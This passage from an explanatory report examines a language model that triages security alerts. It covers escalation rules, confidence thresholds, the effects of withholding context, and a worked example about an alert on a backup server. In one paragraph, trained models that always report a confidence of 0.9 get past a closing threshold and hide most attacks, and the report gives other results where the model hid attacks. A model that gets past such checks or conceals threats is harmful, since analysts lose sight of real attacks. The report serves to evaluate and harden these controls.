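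Canale then built a complete pipeline with better alerting software and stricter limits on the model:

- Rare, severe warning signs went straight to analysts.
- Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more also went to analysts, without a model call.
- Gemini 4 reviewed the rest and could close an alert only with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

Over three simulated two-day periods, the alerting software detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of those 127, 102 reached analysts regardless of Gemini 4's verdicts, and the other 25 depended on them. Gemini 4 hid none of the 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Because there were only 25 cases, the true share of attacks hidden could be as high as about 11%. When Canale ran the pipeline on three new simulated periods, the model hid four attacks.

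The limits on the model were only partly responsible for keeping attacks visible. Canale recalculated the results for the same alerts without the limits on closing them, and found that four more attacks would have disappeared, with 2.5 fewer false alarms a day. The alerting software had a larger effect. In one simulated period, with the same model and the same number of false alarms, the pipeline kept 37% of all attacks visible with the simpler software and 67% with the better software.

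The better software often raised several alerts for one attack. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks still had another open alert. A SOC whose software raises only one alert per attack would not have this protection.

Confidence thresholds can also fail completely. Canale trained small models that gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so the threshold never stopped them from closing an alert. One model hid 15 of the 25 attacks. Rules based on facts outside the model's answer, such as the type of alert or the importance of the machine, avoid this problem but send more harmless alerts to analysts.

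Rules about closing alerts can't help with an attack that the software never detects. Canale's pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types used to tune its detection rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types.

### When withheld context causes errors

Hiding context can also make a model less accurate, as it did when Canale removed the staff and device records. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some events are ambiguous until an investigator knows an account's role, a machine's purpose or whether someone approved the maintenance.

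Withholding irrelevant details doesn't guarantee a neutral judgment either. Almost half of the participants in Oberlader and Verschuere's blind group, who saw none of the irrelevant details, departed from the score, nearly always upwards. Oberlader and Verschuere note that people generally overestimate how often sexual offenders reoffend. A model given no information about a company's backups may likewise rely on its training data, where large night-time transfers might appear mostly in accounts of attacks.

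The forensic debate over whether context makes decisions more accurate also applies to triage. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* points out that small changes in a decision threshold can greatly affect accuracy. If a vivid threat report led a model to misjudge 2% of harmless alerts instead of 1%, it would add about 1,000 false alarms to every 100,000 alerts.

Whether added context helps may depend on its kind. A change ticket for the affected server can resolve an alert, while a report about another company may only make the model more suspicious. A SOC can find out which items help by running the paired-context test on alerts with known answers and counting the errors that each item fixes and causes. Delaying an item until the model needs it is often better than removing it.

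### The backup-server alert in a combined workflow

The following workflow illustrates how these methods could be combined for the backup-server alert. The details are invented, and nobody has tested the whole combination.

1. Software hides the alert's title and gives the model only the log record and its identifier. The model writes that a service account logged in at 02:14 and copied 40 GB to an outside address. It lists a backup, a migration, a mistake and a theft as possible explanations, and the software saves this reading.
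2. The model receives the most objective and relevant context. The backup schedule has no job at 02:14, the server normally sends about 40 GB a night to a different address, and the new address belongs to a large hosting company.
3. Software prepares the less direct evidence. Three threat lists contain the address, but two of them credit the third, so the software merges them into one entry and labels it eight months old. The past ticket concerns another server, so it counts only towards the base rate.
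4. Software holds back the report on the criminal group, because nothing in the log points to that group in particular. It also holds back the note about the administrator's resignation, because nothing shows that a person started the transfer.
5. One agent commits to a verdict and cites the records behind it, and a program checks the citations. A second agent challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides.
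6. A fixed rule forbids the model to close alerts about large transfers from backup servers to unapproved addresses. The alert therefore goes to an analyst, along with the saved first reading and every later change.

Suppose the missing backup job multiplies the odds of an attack by 8, the ordinary volume halves them, and the old threat-list entry doubles them. If these pieces of evidence are independent and the hosting company's name makes no difference, the chance of an attack rises from 1% to about 7.5%. Counting the three list entries separately would raise it to about 24%. The resignation might also raise the chance of an attack, but leaving it out does no harm at this stage because the alert is going to an analyst anyway.

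The analyst calls the storage team and learns that they moved the nightly backup to a new provider and forgot to update the schedule. The analyst confirms that the address belongs to the new provider's service, then closes the alert and records the reason. The storage team corrects the schedule so that the next night's transfer won't look unscheduled.

The workflow needs at least five model calls, so a SOC might reserve it for alerts about important machines. It would also depend on accurate company records. If an intruder had added a false 02:14 job to the schedule, all three agents might have accepted the transfer as a backup, but the fixed rule would still have sent the alert to an analyst.
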